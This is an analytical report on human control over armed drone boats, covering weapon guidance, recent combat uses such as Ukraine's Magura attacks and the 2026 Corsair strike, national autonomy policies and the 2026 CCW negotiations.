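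Professional crews have made the same kind of mistake with real weapons. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members.

On an armed boat, an operator's check of the software may add no protection. If the software wrongly flags one in 100 innocent vessels and the operator independently misjudges one in ten of those, the combined error rate is one in 1,000, but it stays at one in 100 if the operator always agrees with the software. Frequent false alarms may instead lead operators to dismiss alarms by habit, without judging each one, and so to miss a real attack.

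Supporters of automated fire reply that better aim spares bystanders, which is a good point. With the invented error figures from the earlier calculation, the software would miss about 50 times for every ten hits at 1 km, and the manual gunner about 220 times. A boat that can hit from farther away also has more time to give a warning.

The benefit is greatest if the navy doesn't use all the extra range. For every ten hits at 500 metres, the manual gunner would miss with about 50 rounds and the software with about 12. The operator would also judge the target from an image twice as wide as at 1 km. Firing from 1 km gives up both advantages, but commanders will often accept that because it keeps the drone farther from the enemy's guns. If the operator has approved the wrong boat, more accurate fire only makes its crew more likely to die.

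The order of the steps may matter as much as the quality of the software. An operator who has to identify a contact before seeing the machine's label forms an opinion first, although Holbrook and colleagues found that many people will abandon their first opinion. In the P38's live-fire run, the person reportedly identified the threat and the software followed. On the US boat of 2019, the software raised the alert and a person responded. It is hard to avoid having the software go first on a long patrol in a busy strait, because two operators can't inspect a thousand vessels a day without help deciding where to look.

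## Control after launch: guided missiles and explosive boats

A gunner's control over a bullet ends when the gun fires, but guided missiles and explosive boats can change course until they hit something. A person may still be correcting their aim seconds before impact, or may have made the last decision hours earlier. A manufacturer can describe both arrangements as human control, but a person who made the last decision hours earlier has much less chance of sparing a target that turns out to be a fishing boat.

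### Four kinds of guidance

Terminal guidance is the steering in the last stretch before impact. Some missiles have a camera in the nose and send its picture to an operator, who can move the aim point during the flight. Others fly towards a spot of laser light reflected from the target, as the Cirit missile fired from Turkey's ULAQ did in 2021. A person or a tracker has to keep the laser on the target until impact.

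Many missiles steer themselves to their targets after launch. According to The Independent's *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat*, Ukraine's Magura V7 boat can carry modified American Sidewinders, which follow the heat of an aircraft. The operator picks the aircraft and fires, but can do nothing if the missile then turns towards a flare.

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving at a target. A crew can launch one before anyone has found a target.

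| Weapon | What a person can do after launch | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missile with a video link | Move the aim point, or steer into open water | Seconds before impact |
| Laser-guided missile | Move the laser spot or switch it off | Seconds before impact |
| Self-homing missile | Usually nothing | At launch |
| Loitering munition with an operator | Choose the target, and on some types abort the dive | During the search or the dive |
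| Loitering munition that searches alone | Nothing, unless it has a link | At launch, before anyone has seen the target |

Even with a perfect picture, an operator can't wait until the last second. A missile that can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared moves ½at² off its line in t seconds. If it has to miss by a distance D, and the picture, the operator and the command together take s seconds, the operator needs to see the problem this long before impact:

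t = s + √(2D/a)

With a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared and a delay of two and a half seconds, an operator has to notice a reason to divert a missile at least 5.7 seconds before impact to make it miss by 100 metres. At 180 metres a second, the missile is then still about 1 km from the target, where a small boat's crew may be hard to make out. The picture keeps improving as the missile gets closer, but anything the operator first notices in that time comes too late for a 100-metre miss.

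### Missiles launched from drone boats

In March 2017 Rafael announced that its Protector boat had fired several Spike missiles and hit simulated enemy targets. *Rafael Completes First-Ever Missile Firing from its "Protector" USV* (IsraelDefense, 2017) called this the first missile firing from an operational remote-controlled surface drone and listed the missiles among the boat's remotely operated equipment. According to *Israel Tests Missile-Launching Drone Boat* (The Maritime Executive), the Protector's Spike ER missile sends video to a person who can direct the missile's aim from the boat's control console.

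On this boat a person could choose the target, fire, and keep correcting the aim. But the operator is on shore or on another ship, so the missile's images have to travel to the boat and then over the boat's control link. Spike ERs commonly trail an optical fibre back to the launcher, which an enemy can't jam, but the radio link between the boat and the operator is easier to jam. Spikes can also lock on to a target and home by themselves, so if that link failed, a missile already locked on would probably keep homing, and the operator could no longer turn it away. Neither account reports a test of this, or any case in which an operator redirected a missile.

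In 2021, during a NATO exercise off Portugal, the experimental Royal Navy boat MADFOX launched a Switchblade 300, a loitering munition small enough to fire from a tube. A Puma reconnaissance drone provided the targeting information, according to Scott in *Switchblade 300 fired from USV as part of US/UK sensor-to-shooter demo*. The Puma also relayed communications so that British and American control stations could pass tasks to each other.

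This arrangement can give the operator two views of the target, one from the Puma and one from the munition. It can also mean that one person finds the target and another attacks it. If the Puma's crew reports a position that is off by 50 metres and two similar boats are close together, the Switchblade's operator may confidently pick the wrong one. The demonstration mainly tested whether the two navies' systems could work together, so it is weak evidence of how well an operator could correct such a mistake.

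The US Fifth Fleet was clearer about who decided. On 23 October 2023 its Task Force 59, which tests drones and AI in the Middle East, fired loitering munitions several times from a Devil Ray speedboat in the Gulf. An operator ashore made the engagement decisions, and every shot hit, as Binnie, in *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions*, reported. (The fleet called the munition LMAMS, the name of the US Army programme that bought the Switchblade.)

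The fleet's video shows the feed from the munition's camera as it is guided towards a floating target. Either a person or an image tracker could have guided it, and neither would have had much difficulty because the target was stationary. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" command for aborting an attack, but Binnie doesn't mention anyone using it in the exercise.

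If a navy treats the launch of a loitering munition as the approval, the operator may be agreeing to attack something nobody has looked at closely. A second approval just before the dive gives better protection, because by then the operator has seen the target through the munition's camera. However, it requires a working link at that moment.

### When the boat is the weapon

On a boat with a gun, a navy can let software steer while a person controls the gun. This division doesn't work on a one-way attack boat, because the boat attacks by steering into its target. A program steering the boat toward a pier is doing ordinary navigation ten miles out and terminal guidance at the end, and it doesn't have to change in between.

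People can still decide whether to launch the boat, arm the charge, commit the boat to a particular target and, on some designs, set off the explosion. Arming late is safer for everyone along the route, since an unarmed boat that goes astray is mainly a collision hazard. But the arming command then has to get through close to the enemy, where jamming is most likely. The Independent noted that Magura consoles have safety switches but did not explain which of these steps they block.

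An attack boat is much easier to call off late than a missile. If the boat is travelling at 40 knots and slows by 2 metres per second every second once its engine cuts out, it needs about 106 metres to stop, plus 51 metres for the same two-and-a-half-second delay. The operator can therefore call off the attack until the boat is about 160 metres from the target, compared with 1 km for the missile.

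Control after launch depends on the boat responding to commands. In August 1944 the US Navy used radio-controlled landing craft, each carrying four tons of TNT, to blow up obstacles off the beaches of southern France. Crews on 27 control vessels steered 54 of them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack* (2026) reports that the craft cleared paths at one landing zone, though one explosion caused heavy casualties on a submarine chaser. At another zone most malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that were veering towards friendly ships.

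### Turkey's attack boats

The ULAQ Kama, which appeared at an Istanbul arms fair in July 2023, was 6.3 metres long and weighed 1.3 tonnes. According to Karle's *IDEF 2023* (2023), it could be operated remotely in a semi-autonomous mode and also had a "fully autonomous" mode that used visual navigation.

Visual navigation could mean that the boat works out where it is by comparing the coastline on its cameras with stored pictures. This would be useful against jamming, because a boat steering by compass alone with a one-degree error ends up 32 metres off its line after a nautical mile, enough to miss a moored patrol boat. The phrase could also mean that the boat locks on to the image of a ship and follows it. Karle uses it to describe how the boat finds its way, which is not a claim that software picks the target. An operator could presumably turn the boat away in the remote mode, but the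 published description leaves open whether this is possible in the autonomous mode.

Aselsan makes a bolder claim for the Albatros-S. It advertises that the boats can navigate and carry out tasks in formation "independent of central control", and that one or more boats, in swarms of up to eight, can attack a target. This wording covers both keeping formation without a central controller, which is a navigation feature useful if the link fails, and dividing up enemy ships without one, which would be a targeting function.

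In the public test off Mersin in October 2023, one Albatros-S ran into a target at high speed and exploded. The trial did not test a swarm, because it used only one boat, or target selection, because the testers had presumably set out the target. It is not public who steered the boat on the last stretch or whether anyone could have stopped it.

The boat has a radio link, a mobile-phone link and a narrow-bandwidth satellite link. In a long-range attack, the operator may have only the satellite link, which can carry a position report or an order to turn back, but not much live video. The operator might therefore be able to call the boat off but not see enough to know when to do so.

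### Ukraine's attack boats

In Ukraine's early attacks, people chose the targets and steered the boats. Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate* (2024) describes Magura operators in Kyiv, more than 1,000 km from the ships they attacked. Each used two computers and a control panel, and a mission could last a day or two.

In May 2023 they went after the Ivan Khurs, a Russian intelligence ship, about 120 km from the Bosphorus. The link failed when the boats were about 100 metres away. The operators could neither see nor steer, and the boats did not finish the attack by themselves. When the link returned, the operators followed the ship for about six hours under fire, losing several boats to damage or empty tanks, until by their account one reached it. (Russia said that the ship's crew had destroyed the attackers.)

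Modest automation could have covered the gap. A boat at 40 knots takes about five seconds to travel 100 metres, and a ship crossing at 15 knots moves about 38 metres in that time. A boat aimed at the middle of a 95-metre hull and left to run straight would therefore strike near the stern, and with a slightly longer gap it would miss. With software that kept its bow pointed at the ship's image, the boat would hit without any link. The operator would still have chosen the ship, but could not call off the attack in those last five seconds.

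Operators also changed targets during missions. In February 2024 the convoy they were hunting got under way a few hours before the boats arrived. This reduced their chances against the main target, so they attacked the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov instead and sank it. By then they were sending more than five boats at a time. They usually aimed the first at the engines, to stop the ship, and later ones at a weak point or a hole that an earlier boat had made. Somebody watching the damage had to decide where the next boat should go.

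By late 2025, both of Ukraine's sea-drone services were giving software a larger role. In *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions*, Lukatsky and Gatopoulos (2025) reported that Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych of the Security Service said the new Sea Baby had AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting. Its crew still controlled it from a van. "Assisted" suggests that the software labels a vessel and the crew decides, but it is unclear from his remark what the boat does if the crew loses contact after the label appears. Lukashevych also said the boat had several layers of self-destruct to prevent capture, which could serve as a crude way to call off an attack in open water.

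The commander of Group 13, the military-intelligence unit that runs the Maguras, told The Independent that finding a target was "part operator, part AI". He said that in future a crew would launch a boat and it would search independently, distinguish civilian ships from military ones and "make more of the decisions". He was describing a plan, and his wording leaves it unclear whether the boat would decide whether to attack.

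Outside assessments from that period fit his description of the present better than that of the future. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) concluded that drones with machine-learning functions such as terminal guidance still needed an operator for tasks like identifying the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise describes AI as improving particular functions, including recognition, tracking and navigation over the last mile. Both cover drones in general, so they can't rule out a more independent boat.

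### The Corsairs at Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, three American Corsair sea drones exploded at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) describes the Corsair as a 24-foot boat, made by the Texan company Saronic, that carries up to 1,000 pounds at 35 knots. The target was a submarine and ship maintenance facility, according to *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East.

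The choice of target is the easiest part to establish. A maintenance facility does not move, and according to Inside Unmanned Systems, the midget submarine in the video was hanging from a gantry with its conning tower removed. Planners could have picked the spot from aerial photographs days earlier, so software did not need to search for a target.

CENTCOM did not disclose who or what steered the boats on their final approach. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*, wrote that the boats approached "independently", and Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026) reported that they came in at different angles. From above, three boats steered remotely by operators would look the same as three boats following stored routes. Crissy's (2026) headline, *US deploys autonomous ‘suicide boats’ in combat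 for first time*, calls the boats autonomous, but the article describes them as designed for either autonomous or remotely controlled missions.

Part of the video comes from a camera aboard a Corsair during its final approach. Since that boat blew up, it must have transmitted the footage beforehand, so a person could have been watching and could probably have been steering too. However, video sometimes gets through when commands don't, and CENTCOM may have let the software finish the run even with a working link.

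Descriptions of the Corsair in general allow for almost any arrangement:

- It can work autonomously, in a swarm or by remote control, with a person deciding over a two-way link on matters such as the use of weapons, according to Sandboxx (2026).
- The Jerusalem Post describes it as designed to work alone or in a swarm with a human operator in the loop.
- In a demonstration that Janes covered, a user set waypoints and drew a search area, and the boat looked for objects inside it.
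- A month before the strike, an operator piloted one from afar to rescue two helicopter crew, as AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reported.
- Its software reportedly also lets it operate without communications or satellite navigation.

The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) took the use of a slow boat in a daylight attack as a sign that Iran could no longer defend the base well. If so, Iran was probably not jamming much either, and an operator would have had little trouble steering the boat all the way to its target. That makes remote control plausible but doesn't show that it was used.

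It is equally uncertain whether anyone could have called the boats off. An aircraft was filming the attack, so commanders may have had a live view of the pier and could have seen a reason to stop, such as a civilian boat coming alongside. They would also have needed a command link that the boats still responded to.

| Boat | Who chose the target | Who guided the last stretch | Could a person call it off? |
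|---|---|---|---|
| ULAQ Kama | Not public | Operator in remote mode; unclear in autonomous mode | Presumably in remote mode; otherwise unclear |
| Albatros-S, 2023 test | Presumably the testers | Not public | Not public |
| Magura, 2023–24 attacks | People, sometimes during the mission | Operators | Yes, while the link worked |
| Sea Baby, 2025 version | Crew, with software's help | Crew in a van; software's share not public | Presumably, while the link works |
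| Corsair, July 2026 | People, almost certainly before launch | Not public | Not public |

### A fixed target and the cruise-missile comparison

People disagree about whether the Corsairs would count as autonomous weapons even if they did make the whole run alone, following stored routes to stored coordinates.

People who argue that an explosive boat following a stored route is not an autonomous weapon can compare it to a cruise missile. A Tomahawk flies hundreds of miles to a place that people have chosen, correcting its course with satellite positioning and images of the ground, and few people call it an autonomous weapon. The boat does the same at sea. Governments define autonomous weapons differently, but their definitions usually require the machine to select the target as well as attack it, and this boat does not select its target.

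The comparison leaves out speed, however. A cruise missile at 480 knots covers 200 nautical miles in 25 minutes, while a Corsair at 35 knots needs nearly six hours. If planners checked a pier at dawn, the boat would hit it around midday, when dockyard workers might be on it or a ferry alongside. A human, not the software, still chooses the target, but the information behind that choice is much older when the boat arrives.

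An explosive boat also has to travel among other vessels. A missile passes over a wooden dhow, but the boat must detect the dhow and steer around it. If the boat fails to do so and its charge explodes on contact, it can kill a crew that neither a person nor a program selected as a target.

Slowness also has an advantage, because a boat can stop and wait, and a commander has hours to recall it. This advantage depends on a communications link. Newer Tomahawks can receive new orders in flight, so commanders have less control over a boat that cuts its link to avoid detection than over one of these missiles.

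The cruise-missile view seems right about who selects the target, provided the software only goes to a set place. But it is a poor argument that the control is good enough, because an old decision can be a bad one whoever made it. If the software uses the camera to compare the pier ahead with a stored picture of that pier, it is confirming a location, but if it heads for anything near the pier that looks like a submarine, it is choosing a target, even though the mission order might be worded the same way.

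### Moving ships and several targets

An explosive boat can't rely on coordinates alone for long when attacking a moving ship. Ten minutes after its position is reported, a ship travelling at 15 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 20 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle covers about 700. The boat needs either new reports from people or a way to search for the ship on its own.

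An operator who marks a ship on the screen and lets the software follow it has still chosen the target, although the tracker may switch to another ship, as it can with gunfire. If the operator supplies only a description and an area, the software selects the ship that matches. If the boat can then attack without further human approval, it is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense of the term.

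Mistakes are also more likely in such a search because most ships are civilian. Suppose the area holds five warships and 200 civilian vessels, and the software recognises every warship but mistakes 2% of the civilian vessels for warships. It would identify nine candidates, four of them civilian. An operator checking the pictures would probably reject most of those four. A boat without a link to its operator would have a 44% chance of attacking a civilian vessel if it picked one of the nine at random.

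A swarm also has to divide the targets among its boats. If each of eight boats independently picked one of four ships at random, there would be a 38% chance that at least one ship was left untargeted. Engineers therefore have a good military reason to let the boats coordinate and adjust when a boat sinks or a ship turns away.

Some of the coordination between boats can stay within a human decision. If a commander approves attacks on four particular ships and boat five takes over boat three's target, the software has changed only which boat attacks an approved ship. But if the boats find a fifth ship and assign two boats to attack it, the software has added a target that the commander did not approve. A navy could forbid this by limiting the boats to a fixed list of ships, but the boats would then have to recognise each listed ship, which is hard when a fleet has several of the same class.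 And if the crew of a listed ship surrenders after the link to the boats has failed, nobody can take that ship off the list.

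## National policies on human judgment over force

Every government that builds armed drone boats has promised in some form that people will stay responsible for the use of force. The promises differ in wording, most come from ministries and diplomats, and they rarely mention boats. Three hypothetical weapons help to show what they allow:

- The single-target gun fires by itself, but only after a person has approved one particular boat, as in BAE's P38 trial.
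- The line gun may fire at any boat that crosses a set line during the next hour. An officer draws the line and switches the gun on.
- The searching boat carries an explosive charge. After losing contact with its operator, it looks for a ship that matches a stored description and rams it.

### Control, judgment and involvement

"Human control" ordinarily means that a person can direct and stop a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and many campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control" so that pressing a button whenever a light comes on does not count as control.

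The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a person can make that judgment hours before the weapon fires. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" is the broadest of these phrases, because an engineer who sets a limit in the software is also involved.

A naval minefield shows the difference. The admiral who orders it has judged that enemy ships will come that way, and people are involved at every stage until the mines enter the water. After that, nobody controls which ship sets them off. The line gun is similar, except that it can aim and an operator may be able to switch it off.

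Diplomats blur these distinctions, however. Some count limits set in advance as a form of control, which leaves "control" meaning little more than the other two phrases. The important questions are which human acts a government accepts as enough and when they must take place.

### Britain

The Ministry of Defence set out the British position in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its June 2022 policy on military AI. The policy requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, such as a person supervising in real time or setting the limits within which the weapon operates. The ministry also argued that real-time supervision can be a handicap. For example, a ship facing hypersonic missiles may need a defence that opens fire faster than anyone could react.

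The same policy's ethical principle on responsibility requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Britain therefore promises control as well as involvement, but the control can consist of limits set before the weapon goes to sea. The policy does not list contexts or set a minimum level of involvement for any of them.

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns the policy into instructions for the ministry's staff. The ministry published the mandatory first part in November 2024. Each major part of the defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and the more serious ones go to senior committees or ministers for approval. These rules assign responsibility for each project but don't specify who must look at a particular target, such as a speedboat, before a gun fires at it.

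The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for many more uncrewed and autonomous systems, and for a network linking sensors to weapons by 2027. It did not replace the 2022 formula. If the network works as planned, one officer will be able to approve more attacks in less time, so the lack of a minimum will matter more.

### The United States

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, is the most precise of these texts. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. American officials have explained in the UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

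Under the 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track targets, determine when to fire, and home in on them.

A specific target group can be a particular flotilla of enemy ships, so a swarm of attack boats could still count as semi-autonomous if the boats divided the targets in an approved flotilla among themselves.

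Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. There are also standing exemptions, including one the Pentagon added in 2023 for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed crewless vessels by selecting and engaging "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A drone is clearly materiel, but a speedboat with four people aboard is a harder case because shooting at the boat endangers them.

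The directive binds the department's staff and contractors, but it is not a statute, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, although Congress has required the department to report any change within 30 days. Other countries therefore can't rely on it as they could on a treaty.

### What NATO adds for Britain and Turkey

Britain and Turkey have also accepted NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, which the alliance adopted in October 2021. The principles require clear human responsibility for AI applications, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

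NATO's AI strategy, which it published in summary, is a political commitment that no court can enforce. Its principles cover all military AI, including software that schedules repairs, but the requirement for a way to deactivate the system is more specific than "context-appropriate involvement". On a boat without a communications link, deactivation would have to be triggered by something aboard, such as a timer or a program that checks for faults.

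### Israel, Turkey and Singapore

Israel has no published policy as detailed as the British or American ones, so the best guide to its position is its diplomats' statements in Geneva. In 2018 they argued that people would exercise judgment during research, programming, testing and approval, and in deciding to use a weapon, and that the machine would then do what people had designed it to do. On this view, the last human judgment could come when someone orders the weapon switched on.

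Turkish diplomats have supported human control in the talks but resisted a pre-emptive ban on weapons that, in their view, did not yet exist. They have not specified when in an attack a human must have control. This matters because Turkish industry advertises explosive boats that work "independent of central control".

Singapore's defence ministry announced in 2021 that military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. Under the first principle, both developers and users are accountable for the results. Singapore and Britain were among the co-hosts of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The participating governments that endorsed the summit's *Blueprint for Action* agreed to maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force. The document does not define "involvement", "judgment" or "control".

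Britain, Israel, Turkey and Singapore endorsed a legally non-binding, American-led political declaration on military AI in 2023. Under it, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and personnel should exercise appropriate care.

| Text | Who exercises judgment | When | Over what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British policy, 2022 | No particular post | During an attack or when setting limits beforehand | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Ministry policy, published |
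| JSP 936, 2024 | Project teams, senior officers, ministers | Throughout a project | Risks of defence AI | Mandatory inside the ministry; first part published |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Commanders and operators; senior officials for reviews | When using the weapon; reviews before development and fielding | Use of force | Binding inside the department; published in full |
| NATO principles, 2021 | No particular post | During development and use | All military AI | Political commitment; published in summary |
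| Israel's UN statements | Everyone from designers to commanders | Up to the decision to use the weapon | Autonomous weapons | Not binding |
| Turkey's UN statements | People, not further specified | Not specified | Autonomous weapons | Not binding |
| Singapore's principles, 2021 | Developers and users | During development and use | Military AI | Ministry principles, published in brief |

General Assembly votes are a cruder guide to national policy. In 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. Britain, Singapore and the United States voted in favour. Israel and Turkey were among the eight states that abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

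The United States and Israel later moved to outright opposition. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The resolutions had also changed. The 2023 text called for the secretary-general to collect views. In 2025 the committee called for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The 2026 resolution called on states to "advance to negotiations". A government could have supported the 2023 resolution and opposed the 2026 one without changing its position on human judgment over the use of force.

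A state can vote against a text that demands human control without opposing human control itself. In 2025 Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States voted against a First Committee resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, according to a United Nations summary of the session. Yet Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

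### The three weapons under each policy

All of these governments accept that the laws of war apply to whatever they build, so a weapon that a policy permits can still be illegal to use in a particular place.

| Policy | Single-target gun | Line gun | Searching boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Permits | Leaves open; depends on the context | Forbids it if nobody has set suitable limits; otherwise leaves open |
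| United States | Permits without senior review | Permits after review, or without it for some supervised defence of the boat | Permits only after review or a waiver |
| NATO | Permits | Leaves open | Leaves open, but requires a way to deactivate it |
| Israel | Permits | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Turkey | Permits | Leaves open | Hard to reconcile with "human control" in its ordinary sense, but not expressly forbidden |
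| Singapore | Permits | Leaves open | Leaves open |

Under the American definitions, the single-target gun is clearly semi-autonomous, because the operator selects the target and the software only decides when to fire. That classification would change if the same gun had a second mode in which it chose its own targets. The senior review covers what a weapon can do, so it would apply even if the navy promised to leave that mode switched off.

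Phalanx, an automatic gun already used on crewed British and American warships, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a person. Few people object, because almost nothing harmless flies at a warship as fast as a missile. A gun that fired at any boat crossing a set line would pose a greater risk to innocent people, because many harmless boats cross such lines.

Britain's word "context" covers this difference, and simple arithmetic shows how much work it has to do. If innocent boats cross a line at random, at an average rate of c an hour, the probability that at least one crosses while the gun is active for T hours is:

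1 − e^(−cT)

Near a fishing harbour where two innocent boats cross the line every hour on average, the probability that at least one crosses is 86% in one hour and 28% in ten minutes. At the mouth of a closed naval base, where one strays across each week on average, it is 0.6% in an hour. The gun, the line and the officer's approval are the same in both places. A British commander could reasonably call the arrangement at the naval base context-appropriate and the one near the harbour reckless, but the policy sets no probability that separates the two.

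Under the American directive, senior officials would review the line gun's design, tests and intended use before the navy received it. But if the navy described the gun as supervised self-defence against materiel targets, it might avoid that review, leaving the commander on the spot as the main safeguard. This gap matters for a drone boat because most of the small boats that come near it will have people aboard.

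The policies differ more in principle on the searching boat. The original American directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on crewless platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves after losing communications. The current definitions have much the same effect. A boat that can choose a new ship is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or seek an operator's input. Without a link to an operator, it would have to stop.

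Such limits can reduce the danger considerably. A boat with three hours of fuel at 35 knots can reach any point within 105 nautical miles, an area of about 35,000 square nautical miles. If its search authority expires after half an hour, it can reach only about 960 square nautical miles in that time. Britain might accept setting these limits in advance as human involvement. But nobody could check which ship the boat had found, and it is unclear under British policy whether tight limits make up for that.

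Israel's formula is the easiest to satisfy, since designers can exercise judgment when they choose the stored target description and a commander can exercise it when ordering the launch. Israel's record also suggests that the formula allows such weapons. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1990s, searches for enemy radar signals and dives at their source without further human approval. Radars on a battlefield are nearly always military, so the Harpy's targets are easier to identify than a warship among freighters is for a drone boat.

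Turkey's and Singapore's texts settle little about the three cases. Singapore's principles would require someone to be accountable for a bad attack by the searching boat, but that does not mean a person must decide on the attack beforehand.

### Evidence from the sea

Rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a crew may use force, would answer many of these questions. Britain classifies its compendium of them, JSP 398, and other navies are no more open about theirs. There is good reason for this secrecy, because an enemy who knew exactly what would make a crew fire could stop just short of it. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether "context-appropriate" has become an instruction a sailor could follow.

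Legal reviews of new weapons are another possible source of information. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. Britain is a party, but Israel, Turkey, Singapore and the United States are not. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules, and other non-parties may do the same. Britain does not normally publish its reviews, so people outside government generally cannot tell whether its lawyers have considered a boat operating without a communications link.

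Software updates make these legal reviews less reliable. An update could quickly turn the single-target gun into the line gun. A review of the mount as installed on a crewed ship would then be of little use, and the ministry would need to treat the update as a new weapon.

British ministers have repeatedly told Parliament that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. How much this rules out depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. A 2017 Ministry of Defence doctrine publication described an autonomous system as one that could understand higher-level intent and direction. A gun that fires at whatever crosses a line could not meet that standard, so a minister could have truthfully repeated the assurance with such guns in service.

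In its December 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in early 2024. Without a definition, Parliament has no clear way to tell whether a minister's assurance is still true, although it is reasonable to worry that a definition would become outdated or limit Britain's options in negotiations.

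Procurement has so far produced little evidence of national policy on human judgment. The Royal Navy's announcement of its K3 purchase contains no rule for weapons. BAE promised in 2019 that a human would make the final decision, but this is evidence of the manufacturer's design intention, not of a navy requirement.

Of the four countries, Singapore provides the best public evidence of human control in practice, since people operate MARSEC's weapon remotely. The ministry could change this arrangement without breaking any of its 2021 principles.

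American practice fits the directive in at least one case, Task Force 59's firings in 2023, when an operator ashore made the decisions. The directive may not have been the reason, because a commander with a working link and a single practice target had little cause to let the software choose.

### How the Geneva talks reached 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a type of weapon or its remains. The parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They adopted the most recent protocol in 2003.

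In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same document as those that opposed one. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called that text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

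The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the elements of the draft that went into the last session, saying they captured much of the discussion and reflected areas of convergence. The 128 countries agreed on a text in early September, as the Dutch foreign minister announced. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as defining lethal autonomous weapons. Løvold, who favours a treaty, considered the adopted report heavily watered down. This does not necessarily conflict with the ICRC's assessment, which was of the draft.

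By late October, there were two proposed timetables. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

### The November review conference

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. A clear majority still backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, however, all the working parts of that proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed words. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened:

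1. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
2. That became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The presumption later disappeared.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
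4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final version gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will then decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

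By Løvold's account, Russia was the last holdout, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States had also worked to weaken the text. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, listed Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules on a short timetable. Because Russia refused even the late compromises, it is hard to know how much the United States and Israel would eventually have accepted.

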